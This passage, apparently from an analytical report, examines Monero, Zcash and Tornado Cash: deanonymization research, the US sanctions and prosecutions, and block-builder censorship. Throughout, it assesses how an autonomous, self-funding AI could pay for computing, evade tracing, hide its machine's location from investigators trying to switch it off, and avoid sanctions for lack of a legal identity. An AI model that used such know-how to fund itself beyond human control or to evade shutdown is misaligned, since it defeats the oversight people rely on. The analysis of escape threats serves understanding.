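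A larger change, FCMP++, would abolish rings. A payer would instead prove ownership of one coin among all coins ever created on the blockchain. CoinTurk's *Monero stressnet ile FCMP++ testini başlattı* reports that a public test network opened on 6 May 2026 and that the group of candidates would grow from 16 to more than 150 million. According to Head Topics' *Zcash and Monero Upgrade Privacy Infrastructure Amid Regulatory Scrutiny*, Monero still used rings of 16 in late November and had no date for the switch.

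### Zcash's shielded pool

Zcash's proofs should hide a shielded coin among all the others in its pool. *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash* (2018) tested this by examining coins entering and leaving the pool. Newly created coins had to pass through the pool before anyone could spend them elsewhere, and some users moved coins through it in recognisable patterns. Fairly simple rules based on such patterns reduced the overall anonymity set by 69.1 per cent. Relatively few transactions at the time took place entirely inside the pool, where the rules would have had less information to use.

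Later research cited in *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* found that miners and Zcash's founders withdrew coins at regular intervals, which also made their transactions easier to recognise.

Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* reports that Orchard, a shielded pool that opened in May 2022, grew from about 1 million ZEC (Zcash's coin) to more than 4.5 million by June 2026, and that shielded pools contained over 30 per cent of all ZEC in circulation. The larger pool should make the 2018 figure too pessimistic for a typical user today. But the amounts entering and leaving the pool are still public, so its size offers little protection if someone deposits 37.482 ZEC from a transparent address and withdraws the same amount the next day.

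In late May 2026 a researcher discovered a flaw in Zcash's Orchard pool that could have let someone spend the same coins repeatedly. According to Crypto Valley Journal, the flaw did not endanger users' privacy, and nobody has shown that anyone exploited it. To repair it, Zcash's developers and network operators disabled Orchard for about 24 hours, so nobody could spend coins in the pool. An AI with all its savings there could not have paid a bill that day, even though ZEC is a native coin with no issuer.

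The longer-term response was a new pool, Ironwood, which opened in July. According to Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*, coins can no longer circulate privately inside Orchard. To enter Ironwood, they must pass through a "turnstile" that counts what leaves the old pool and blocks withdrawals of more than legitimately went in. This protects the currency against counterfeiting that nobody could otherwise see. It also creates another public boundary where an unusual amount could stand out, and it divides users between two pools while they move.

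### Records at both ends

Private payments often begin and end with companies that know their customers' identities. Möser and colleagues consider an investigator with an exchange's record of Monero withdrawals and a merchant's record of payments received. If a coin that a customer withdrew appears in the ring of a payment to the merchant, either the customer made that payment or someone else's software picked the coin as a decoy.

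With today's rings of 16, an average coin serves as a decoy about 15 times. If the merchant receives 0.1 per cent of all Monero payments, the coin will turn up there by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the exchange's customers spends all withdrawn coins directly with this merchant. One match then means that the customer made the payment with probability

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.015} \approx 0.40$$

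If two of the customer's coins both match, the probability rises to about 98 per cent:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.015^2} \approx 0.98$$

These figures are invented, and the calculation covers only coins that go straight from the exchange to the merchant. It still illustrates a problem for an AI that supports itself, because such an AI has to pay for computing repeatedly. An AI that bought Monero from the same service every week and paid the same server company would give investigators about fifty chances a year to find a match, compared with one chance for a person making a single sensitive payment. FCMP++ would defeat this method, because a payment would no longer list a small group of candidates.

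Investigators can also watch the internet traffic that carries a payment to the blockchain. Monero's software can send transactions through Tor, a network that relays traffic to conceal where it came from. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network*, found that a computer using this option first passes its own transactions to just two other computers. An attacker who occupies those connections can recognise the transactions and work out where the computer is. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the live Tor network and on Monero's main and test networks.

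Unlike ledger analysis, this attack must be under way when the payment is sent. It would be slow against an unknown target, but it could reveal the machine's location, which may be more useful to investigators trying to switch off an AI than knowing how much it paid. On ordinary blockchains, wallets often connect through a company's servers, and *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* cites an attack that used timing to identify such users with more than 95 per cent success.

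A mixer can't hide that someone used it. The ledger shows coins coming out of Tornado Cash, and a supplier's exchange may refuse them for that reason alone. An AI that earns USDC through x402 has a similar problem with Monero, because it first has to swap the USDC on a public blockchain. If its supplier accepts only USDC, it has to swap back, and investigators can compare the times and amounts of the two swaps.

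### Fewer places to trade

Regulated exchanges have been dropping Monero. Cryptoast's *Malgré la pression des régulateurs, Monero poursuit son adoption* reported in May 2026 that Binance, OKX and Kraken had all restricted or ended Monero trading. Kraken's restrictions are evidently partial, since the same article includes a partner link for buying Monero there. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Kraken blocks access to privacy coins by location across the EU.

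Zcash has had an easier time. Investing News Network's *Understanding Privacy Coins* attributes this to its optional privacy, which lets users disclose selected transactions to an auditor.

EU law will go further from 10 July 2027, when Article 79 of Regulation 2024/1624 takes effect, according to index.vn's *eu targets privacy coins while leaving bitcoin transfers untouched*. The article, published on EUR-Lex, bans banks, other financial institutions and cryptocurrency firms from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that allow "increased obfuscation of transactions, including through anonymity-enhancing coins". It is less clear from the wording how the ban will apply to an exchange that handles only Zcash's transparent addresses.

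The article regulates firms, so it would not stop an AI, or anyone else, from keeping Monero under its own key. But the AI's suppliers would have less reason to accept Monero. A European server company, for example, could no longer convert it through an account at an EU exchange. Delistings may also drive away ordinary users, whose transactions provide the decoys.

Anyone hiding a large sum also needs market depth, meaning enough buyers and sellers near the current price. A coin's total value gives a rough upper limit on that depth. Investing News Network put Monero's total value at just over $14 billion in January 2026, when the price reached a record of about $791. At that price, the $6.4 billion stolen from Binance would have bought nearly half of all the Monero in existence. The thieves would have pushed the price up long before buying that much, because most owners are not waiting to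 sell. The thieves had already taken a heavy loss swapping stablecoins for ether, which has a much larger market than Monero.

None of this would matter much to an AI converting a week's running costs.

### Rising prices and shielded coins

Demand for privacy coins has grown despite the delistings. According to FXStreet, Zcash gained around 800 per cent in 2025 and Monero about 115 per cent, while Bitcoin fell 2.7 per cent. *Why Is Zcash Rallying Today?* (Daodu, 2026) put Zcash at $1,505 on 21 September, about three times its price at the start of the year. Three days later, *Zcash Crossed $1,600 but Fell 6% in a Day* (Daodu, 2026) reported a new high followed by a sharp drop.

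A rising price shows that people want to own Zcash, not that they use it privately. Daodu lists a US exchange-traded fund among the things that could decide whether the gains last, but investors in such a fund bet on Zcash through the stock market without making shielded payments. The June figures are better evidence of private use. They show strong growth, but they also imply that up to 70 per cent of ZEC was outside the shielded pools. Even shielded coins may belong to long-term owners who rarely move them.

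Higher prices help people hide larger sums. At $1,505 per coin, the 4.5 million ZEC that Orchard contained in June would be worth about $6.8 billion. Someone shielding $1 million would need 664 ZEC, or about 0.015 per cent of the pool. At a third of that price, the same $1 million would be three times as large a share.

Tornado Cash has also been gaining users. FXStreet counted 3,900 in December 2025 and 6,000 in January 2026, before the month had ended. More users mean more possible senders for each withdrawal, provided they avoid the mistakes that *Tutela* and Cristodaro et al. found.

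The rally also made these coins riskier as savings. Head Topics reports that Zcash peaked at $1,700 and had fallen below $1,000 by late November, a loss of more than 40 per cent.

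## What the sanctions and prosecutions of mixing services show

The United States has tried to stop criminals from using mixers by sanctioning the services and prosecuting the people behind them. Tornado Cash is the most informative case for judging how such measures would affect an AI, because its core is a set of smart contracts that nobody can switch off and that keep running whatever penalties are imposed.

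### The 2022 designation

OFAC, the U.S. Treasury's sanctions office, sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. According to *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. That included over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean state hackers, in the largest cryptocurrency theft known at the time. It also included more than $96 million from the Harmony Bridge theft of June 2022 and at least $7.8 million from the Nomad theft, six days before the sanctions. The Treasury accused Tornado Cash of having "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls" against laundering.

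The three thefts total about $559 million, or 8 per cent of the $7 billion, and the Treasury did not itemise the rest. An appeals court later cited an estimate that money launderers accounted for nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022. That estimate covers all mixers, so Tornado Cash's share could have been higher, but the $7 billion may well include a lot of lawful money.

OFAC had sanctioned another mixer, Blender.io, three months earlier. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, says Blender laundered part of the money from the same record theft. Crowell's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, says Tornado Cash differed because OFAC had never before designated a software protocol that was not an entity.

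The designation prohibited Americans, and anyone acting within the United States, from sending money to Tornado Cash or receiving money from it. OFAC listed the mixer's website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts. In November 2022 it reissued the designation, describing Tornado Cash as an organisation run by the owners of its token, TORN, and listing 53 addresses. OFAC said people could still work with the published code if they didn't use it to mix coins, and could apply for a licence to retrieve money they had in the pools.

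### The ruling that unownable code is not property

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury. Coinbase helped pay for the lawsuit, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. In August 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas upheld the sanctions in its *Order* (2023), but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024.

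*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) held that OFAC could not block the pool contracts because they were not property. The sanctions rest on a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett, writing for the court, read property to mean something a person can own, and ownership to include at least some control, such as the right to exclude others. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony that permanently removed the developers' power to change the contracts. Since then nobody has been able to alter them, delete them or keep anyone from using them.

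The Treasury had pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett replied that a contract requires at least two parties, and that someone who uses the pools has only software on the other side. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but a vending machine, unlike the pools, has an owner who can unplug it. Willett considered the pool contracts to be tools that someone might use to provide a service, much as a lawyer uses a computer to give legal advice.

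The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can change, and Willett noted that the developers could disconnect other contracts to comply with sanctions. The court took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an entity that the Treasury could sanction. Willett accepted that the government had good reason to worry about North Korean laundering, and said Congress could update the law.

He also pointed out that the pools kept working, so the sanctions did not prevent the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

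### What the Treasury gave up, and what it kept

On 21 March 2025 the U.S. Treasury Department removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the Texas court. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) quotes the department as having "exercised our discretion" because of the "novel legal and policy issues" involved. The department did not say that the appeals court was right.

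The Treasury had delisted Tornado Cash by choice and might later change its mind, so the users asked for a judgment that would prevent this. Keely (2025), in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*, reports that the Texas judge permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions. Congress could still pass a new law, and the Treasury could still sanction people.

Willkie's *US designates one of the co-founders of Tornado Cash* (2023) describes how OFAC sanctioned Roman Semenov, one of Tornado Cash's three best-known developers, in August 2023. When OFAC removed the software from its sanctions list, it kept Semenov on it under its North Korea programme, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralised finance.

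Willett's reasoning would give little protection to a mixer that has an operator. In his example of such a mixer, the operator takes customers' coins, mixes them and pays them out, so there is a person to contract with and a business to sanction.

Governments can also fine or imprison a mixer's operator. In 2020 FinCEN fined the owner of one mixer $60 million, and Roman Sterlingov is serving a prison sentence for running Bitcoin Fog. The operator of a custodial mixer can also shut it down, or lose control of its servers, while it still holds customers' coins. An AI that used one would be trusting its savings to someone at risk of prosecution.

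### The developers in court

American prosecutors charged Semenov and another developer, Roman Storm, in August 2023. Storm's trial in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ended two years later. The jury's verdict form, *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (2025), lists three counts: conspiracy to launder money, conspiracy to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, and conspiracy to violate sanctions law. The jury convicted him on the second count and could not agree on the other two. DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Storm guilty of money transmission* reports that the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, refused the prosecutors' request to detain him.

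Storm's single conviction may be overturned. According to the DeFi Education Fund, Judge Failla said after the verdict that the conviction's stability was "very much in play". In September 2025 Storm asked her to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. His lawyers argue that failing to prevent a crime does not amount to agreeing to help with it.

Inner City Press (2026) reports that prosecutors asked in March to retry Storm in October on the two undecided counts, and that Failla set the retrial for 26 October on the condition that she had ruled on the acquittal motion by then. On 25 August, with the motion still undecided, she moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

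Dutch authorities arrested the third developer, Alexey Pertsev, in August 2022, the same month as the sanctions. Willkie (2025) cites press reports that a court found him guilty of money laundering and that he was appealing.

The US government delisted Tornado Cash in 2025 and was still pursuing one of its developers in 2026. The two actions raise different legal questions. The Fifth Circuit decided whether OFAC could block code that nobody controls, while the criminal cases concern what people did. The developers had given up control of the pools, but people could change other parts of Tornado Cash, including the registry of relayers, who submit withdrawals for a fee. For most of these withdrawals, the registry collected its own fee and paid it to TORN owners who had locked up their tokens to vote.

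Even so, the cases give future developers of privacy tools little clear guidance. One jury convicted Storm of running an unlicensed business but could not agree on whether he had joined a laundering conspiracy. Until the courts settle the matter, the cautious choice is not to publish such a tool, or at least not to run a website for it or charge a fee.

### What happened to deposits and withdrawals

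*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has the best measurements of the sanctions' effects. It counts the deposits and withdrawals in Tornado Cash's four ether pools on Ethereum from January 2020 to December 2023. The last two rows of the table are calculated from its regression results.

| Weekly average | Before the designation | After it | Change |
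|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Investors reacted as strongly as users. The total value of TORN fell by about 60 per cent within days, a bigger drop than the 40 per cent fall in its price in May 2023, when an attacker took over the token's voting system.

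Given the timing, the designation very likely caused most of the drop in use, and it did so in several ways. Some people presumably stopped because they feared breaking the law. Others lost their usual access when Tornado Cash's main websites went offline. Some exchanges began to block transactions with the sanctioned addresses, which made mixed coins harder to sell. The study cannot separate these causes. Its comparison of deposits also has no control group, such as a similar mixer that OFAC had not sanctioned, and does not adjust for overall activity in cryptocurrency markets.

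The study also can't show who left, which matters a great deal for judging the sanctions. Suppose that criminals made a quarter of the 1,184 weekly deposits, or 296. If every criminal stayed and nearly every lawful user left, about 300 deposits a week would remain, almost exactly what the study found. If both groups had shrunk by the same proportion, the total could be the same, but criminals would have made only about 77 of those deposits.

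### Whether the crowd in the pools shrank

Brownworth and colleagues also report a result that seems to point the other way. The average number of deposits waiting in the pools was higher after the designation than before it, except in the 100-ether pool:

| Pool | Change in average number of waiting deposits | Change in ether |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ether | +1,538 | +154 |
| 1 ether | +575 | +575 |
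| 10 ether | +163 | +1,627 |
| 100 ether | −43 | −4,314 |

They take this as a sign that Tornado Cash remained viable, because a withdrawal hides among the deposits still waiting. That reading is too generous. The "before" figure is an average that goes back to January 2020, so it includes the period when users were first filling the pools. After the designation, withdrawals outnumbered deposits by about 34 a week, as the first table shows, or roughly 2,500 over the 73 weeks to the end of 2023. The pools as a whole must therefore have held fewer deposits by then than on the day OFAC acted.

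The study's charts show a mass withdrawal right after the announcement, then a slow recovery in which the two smaller pools returned to their earlier levels. Tornado Cash therefore stayed useful for hiding small sums. The largest pool, which thieves with large sums need most, ended slightly below its earlier level.

A user's anonymity depends on how quickly new deposits arrive as well as how many are already waiting. Someone who deposits and withdraws the next day is easier to identify if hardly anyone else has deposited in between. Across the four pools, 500 further deposits would arrive in about three days at the earlier rate and more than eleven at the later one. An AI that paid its bills through Tornado Cash would therefore have had to deposit the money much further in advance to get the same anonymity.

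The study ends before the Fifth Circuit's ruling and the delisting. FXStreet's figure of 5,828 withdrawals in December 2025, mentioned in the previous section, is about 1,316 a week, which is more than the average before the sanctions. The two counts may not cover the same pools or blockchains, and a single month in a boom for privacy tools can't show that the delisting caused the recovery. Still, the figure suggests that the damage was not permanent. The contracts had kept running all along, so people could return to them once the legal threat had gone.

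### The companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks

An Ethereum transaction takes effect only when it becomes part of a block, the batch of transactions the network adds to the ledger about every 12 seconds. If every company involved in making blocks left out Tornado Cash transactions, the contracts would still exist but nobody could use them.

Two kinds of company influence whether a Tornado Cash transaction gets into a block. Specialised builders choose transactions and assemble them into blocks. For each block, the network randomly picks a proposer, which usually takes whichever builder's block pays it the most. The proposer sees who built the block and what it pays, but not which transactions are in it. It can still avoid Tornado Cash transactions by accepting blocks only from builders or intermediaries that exclude them.

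Immediately after the designation, several large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions in their blocks. In late August 2023, builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks stopped including them. From then until early December, when the study's data on builders end, Titan Builder, a company with about a tenth of the market, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the large builders processed.

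Brownworth and colleagues credit the change to the Texas court's ruling of 17 August, which upheld the sanctions and so removed doubts about whether they were lawful. That is plausible, but six days later, on 23 August, OFAC sanctioned Semenov and prosecutors announced the charges against him and Storm. A builder could have been reacting to two developers facing prison. The study uses weekly data and places the changes "towards the end of August", which is too imprecise to determine which event mattered more.

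The overall effect on the ledger was small. The study's estimates imply that the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions fell by only about an eighth across all builders, and that estimate is statistically weak. The share fell by about two thirds among builders other than Titan and a smaller firm, Faith Builder, but those two took most of the transactions that the others refused. The share is also a rough measure of censorship, because Tornado Cash had only about 650 transactions a week across some 50,000 blocks, so most blocks would have contained none even if every builder had been willing to include them. The sudden changes by individual builders are better evidence of censorship.

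A simple calculation shows why partial exclusion does so little. If a fraction $c$ of blocks exclude a transaction and the rest would accept it, the average wait is

$$\frac{12 \text{ seconds}}{1 - c}$$

With 89 per cent of blocks closed to Tornado Cash, a withdrawal would take just under two minutes on average. At 99 per cent it would take 20 minutes, and at 99.9 per cent a little over three hours. Brownworth and colleagues cite an earlier study that found delays of only seconds, but they think the system was fragile because it depended so heavily on Titan. They are right that one company's decision could have made matters much worse, but anyone can become a builder, and a user who doesn't mind waiting needs only one builder willing to include the transaction.

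Proposers hardly reacted to the sanctions. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) summarises the study's findings on the ten largest. The top two, which together proposed about 40 per cent of blocks, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout. Some others never did, which shows that exclusion was possible. None of the ten changed its position.

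The researchers argue that the willing proposers acted on principle, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15 to 23 per cent less in priority fees, the extra amounts users offer for faster processing. This is thin evidence, since a proposer would behave the same way if it accepted the best offer without checking who had built the block, or if its lawyers had told it that the sanctions did not cover its work. The researchers acknowledge that a lack of cooperation may reflect an honest belief that the activity was legal. Many proposers and builders may not have been subject to American law.

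### Where legal pressure had an effect

The record divides fairly cleanly between the parts of the system that depended on people and those that did not:

| What a user relies on | Who could change or stop it | Effect of legal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Nobody, since 2020 | None: they kept running |
| Main websites | Whoever ran them | Went offline after the designation |
| Relayers | Each relayer's operator | Any of them could quit, though users can withdraw without one |
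| Relayer registry | The developers, at least in theory | They could disconnect it |
| Exchanges | The companies that own them | Some blocked the sanctioned addresses |
| Block builders | The companies that run them | Most large ones excluded Tornado Cash from late August 2023 |
| Other depositors | Themselves | Most stopped depositing |

Companies and people changed their behaviour because they had something to lose, even if they were not guilty of anything. Most of the builders who dropped Tornado Cash had no connection with laundering, but they had staff, bank accounts and, presumably in many cases, American customers.

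The sanctions had only a temporary effect because they left the contracts intact and relied on other people continuing to fear a penalty. Shutting down a custodial mixer has a more lasting effect because the service disappears along with its operator, although someone else can open another.

### The cost to lawful users

The users who sued had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Kevin Vitale turned to it after someone linked his cryptocurrency activity to his physical address, and Nate Welch wanted to avoid harassment.

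The sanctions treated all of the mixer's users like the North Korean hackers. An American with lawful money in a pool had to ask OFAC for a licence to withdraw it, even though the contract would have released the money at once. Willett also pointed out that people cannot refuse payments to their blockchain addresses, so someone could send a stranger mixed ether without warning and expose the stranger to liability.

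*Ending the Treasury Department's Regulatory Overreach on Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, mainly objects that Congress gave OFAC power over people's property but not over tools that anyone can use. On this view, an agency that can ban one piece of public software without a new law could ban other software too. The users also claimed that the sanctions violated their rights to free speech and due process. They lost those claims in the lower court and did not appeal them, so the Fifth Circuit never considered whether the Constitution protects people who use privacy software.

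At an April 2026 hearing in Roman Storm's criminal case, one prosecutor implied that anyone whose money had mixed with criminals' money in Tornado Cash might also be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. Since every deposit goes into a shared pool, that could include nearly every user. The remark was not a charge, but it could still deter lawful users.

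The government also has a serious argument. The court cites figures showing that North Korea sent 21 per cent of its stolen cryptocurrency through mixers in 2019, 42 per cent in 2020 and more than 65 per cent in 2021, and says that the country uses the money for nuclear and missile programmes. A thief's withdrawal is hard to trace only because honest people have made deposits too, so a measure that drives away honest depositors makes the thief easier to find. Any such measure also reduces Almeida's privacy, because he is hidden by the same group of depositors.

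Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the sanctions hindered the thieves, and there is only weak evidence that they hindered them much. Deposits fell by three quarters, but that may be because honest users left. The 100-ether pool lost only a few dozen deposits on average. Sanctions on named people and prosecutions of operators burden bystanders much less, which is a good reason to prefer them when there is an identifiable person to target.

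### A user with no legal identity

A ban on using Tornado Cash would not deter an AI that had no owner, bank account or nationality. Losing the websites would not hinder it much either, because they were a convenience for people who don't program. An agent able to write its own wallet software could send instructions directly to the contracts, which Willett described as open to "anyone with an internet connection".

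Other people's fear would still affect the AI, which would have fewer depositors to hide among. If it withdrew to a new address with no ether for the fee, it would need a relayer willing to take the risk. Its transactions might wait a few minutes for a builder willing to include them. The most serious difficulty would be spending the money, because its suppliers' exchanges might refuse coins from a sanctioned mixer. Delisting has eased that problem but not ended it, because the Treasury advised cryptocurrency firms in 2022 to treat mixers in general as high-risk.

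The Treasury might prefer to sanction the AI itself by listing its addresses. American hosts, model providers, exchanges and stablecoin issuers would then have to stop dealing with those addresses, even though the AI is indifferent to punishment. The AI's coins, unlike Tornado Cash's pools, can be owned. But the 1977 law requires a foreign country or national to have an interest in the property. If a foreign developer owned the agent, the Treasury could sanction the developer, as it did Semenov. If nobody owned it, the law might not apply, because software is not a foreign national. No court has considered the question, and Congress could amend the law.

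An AI would have trouble challenging a sanction, though the Treasury might have just as much trouble justifying one. Van Loon and the other plaintiffs could sue because they were people whose rights the designation affected. An AI would need a person or company with a similar complaint to sue on its behalf.
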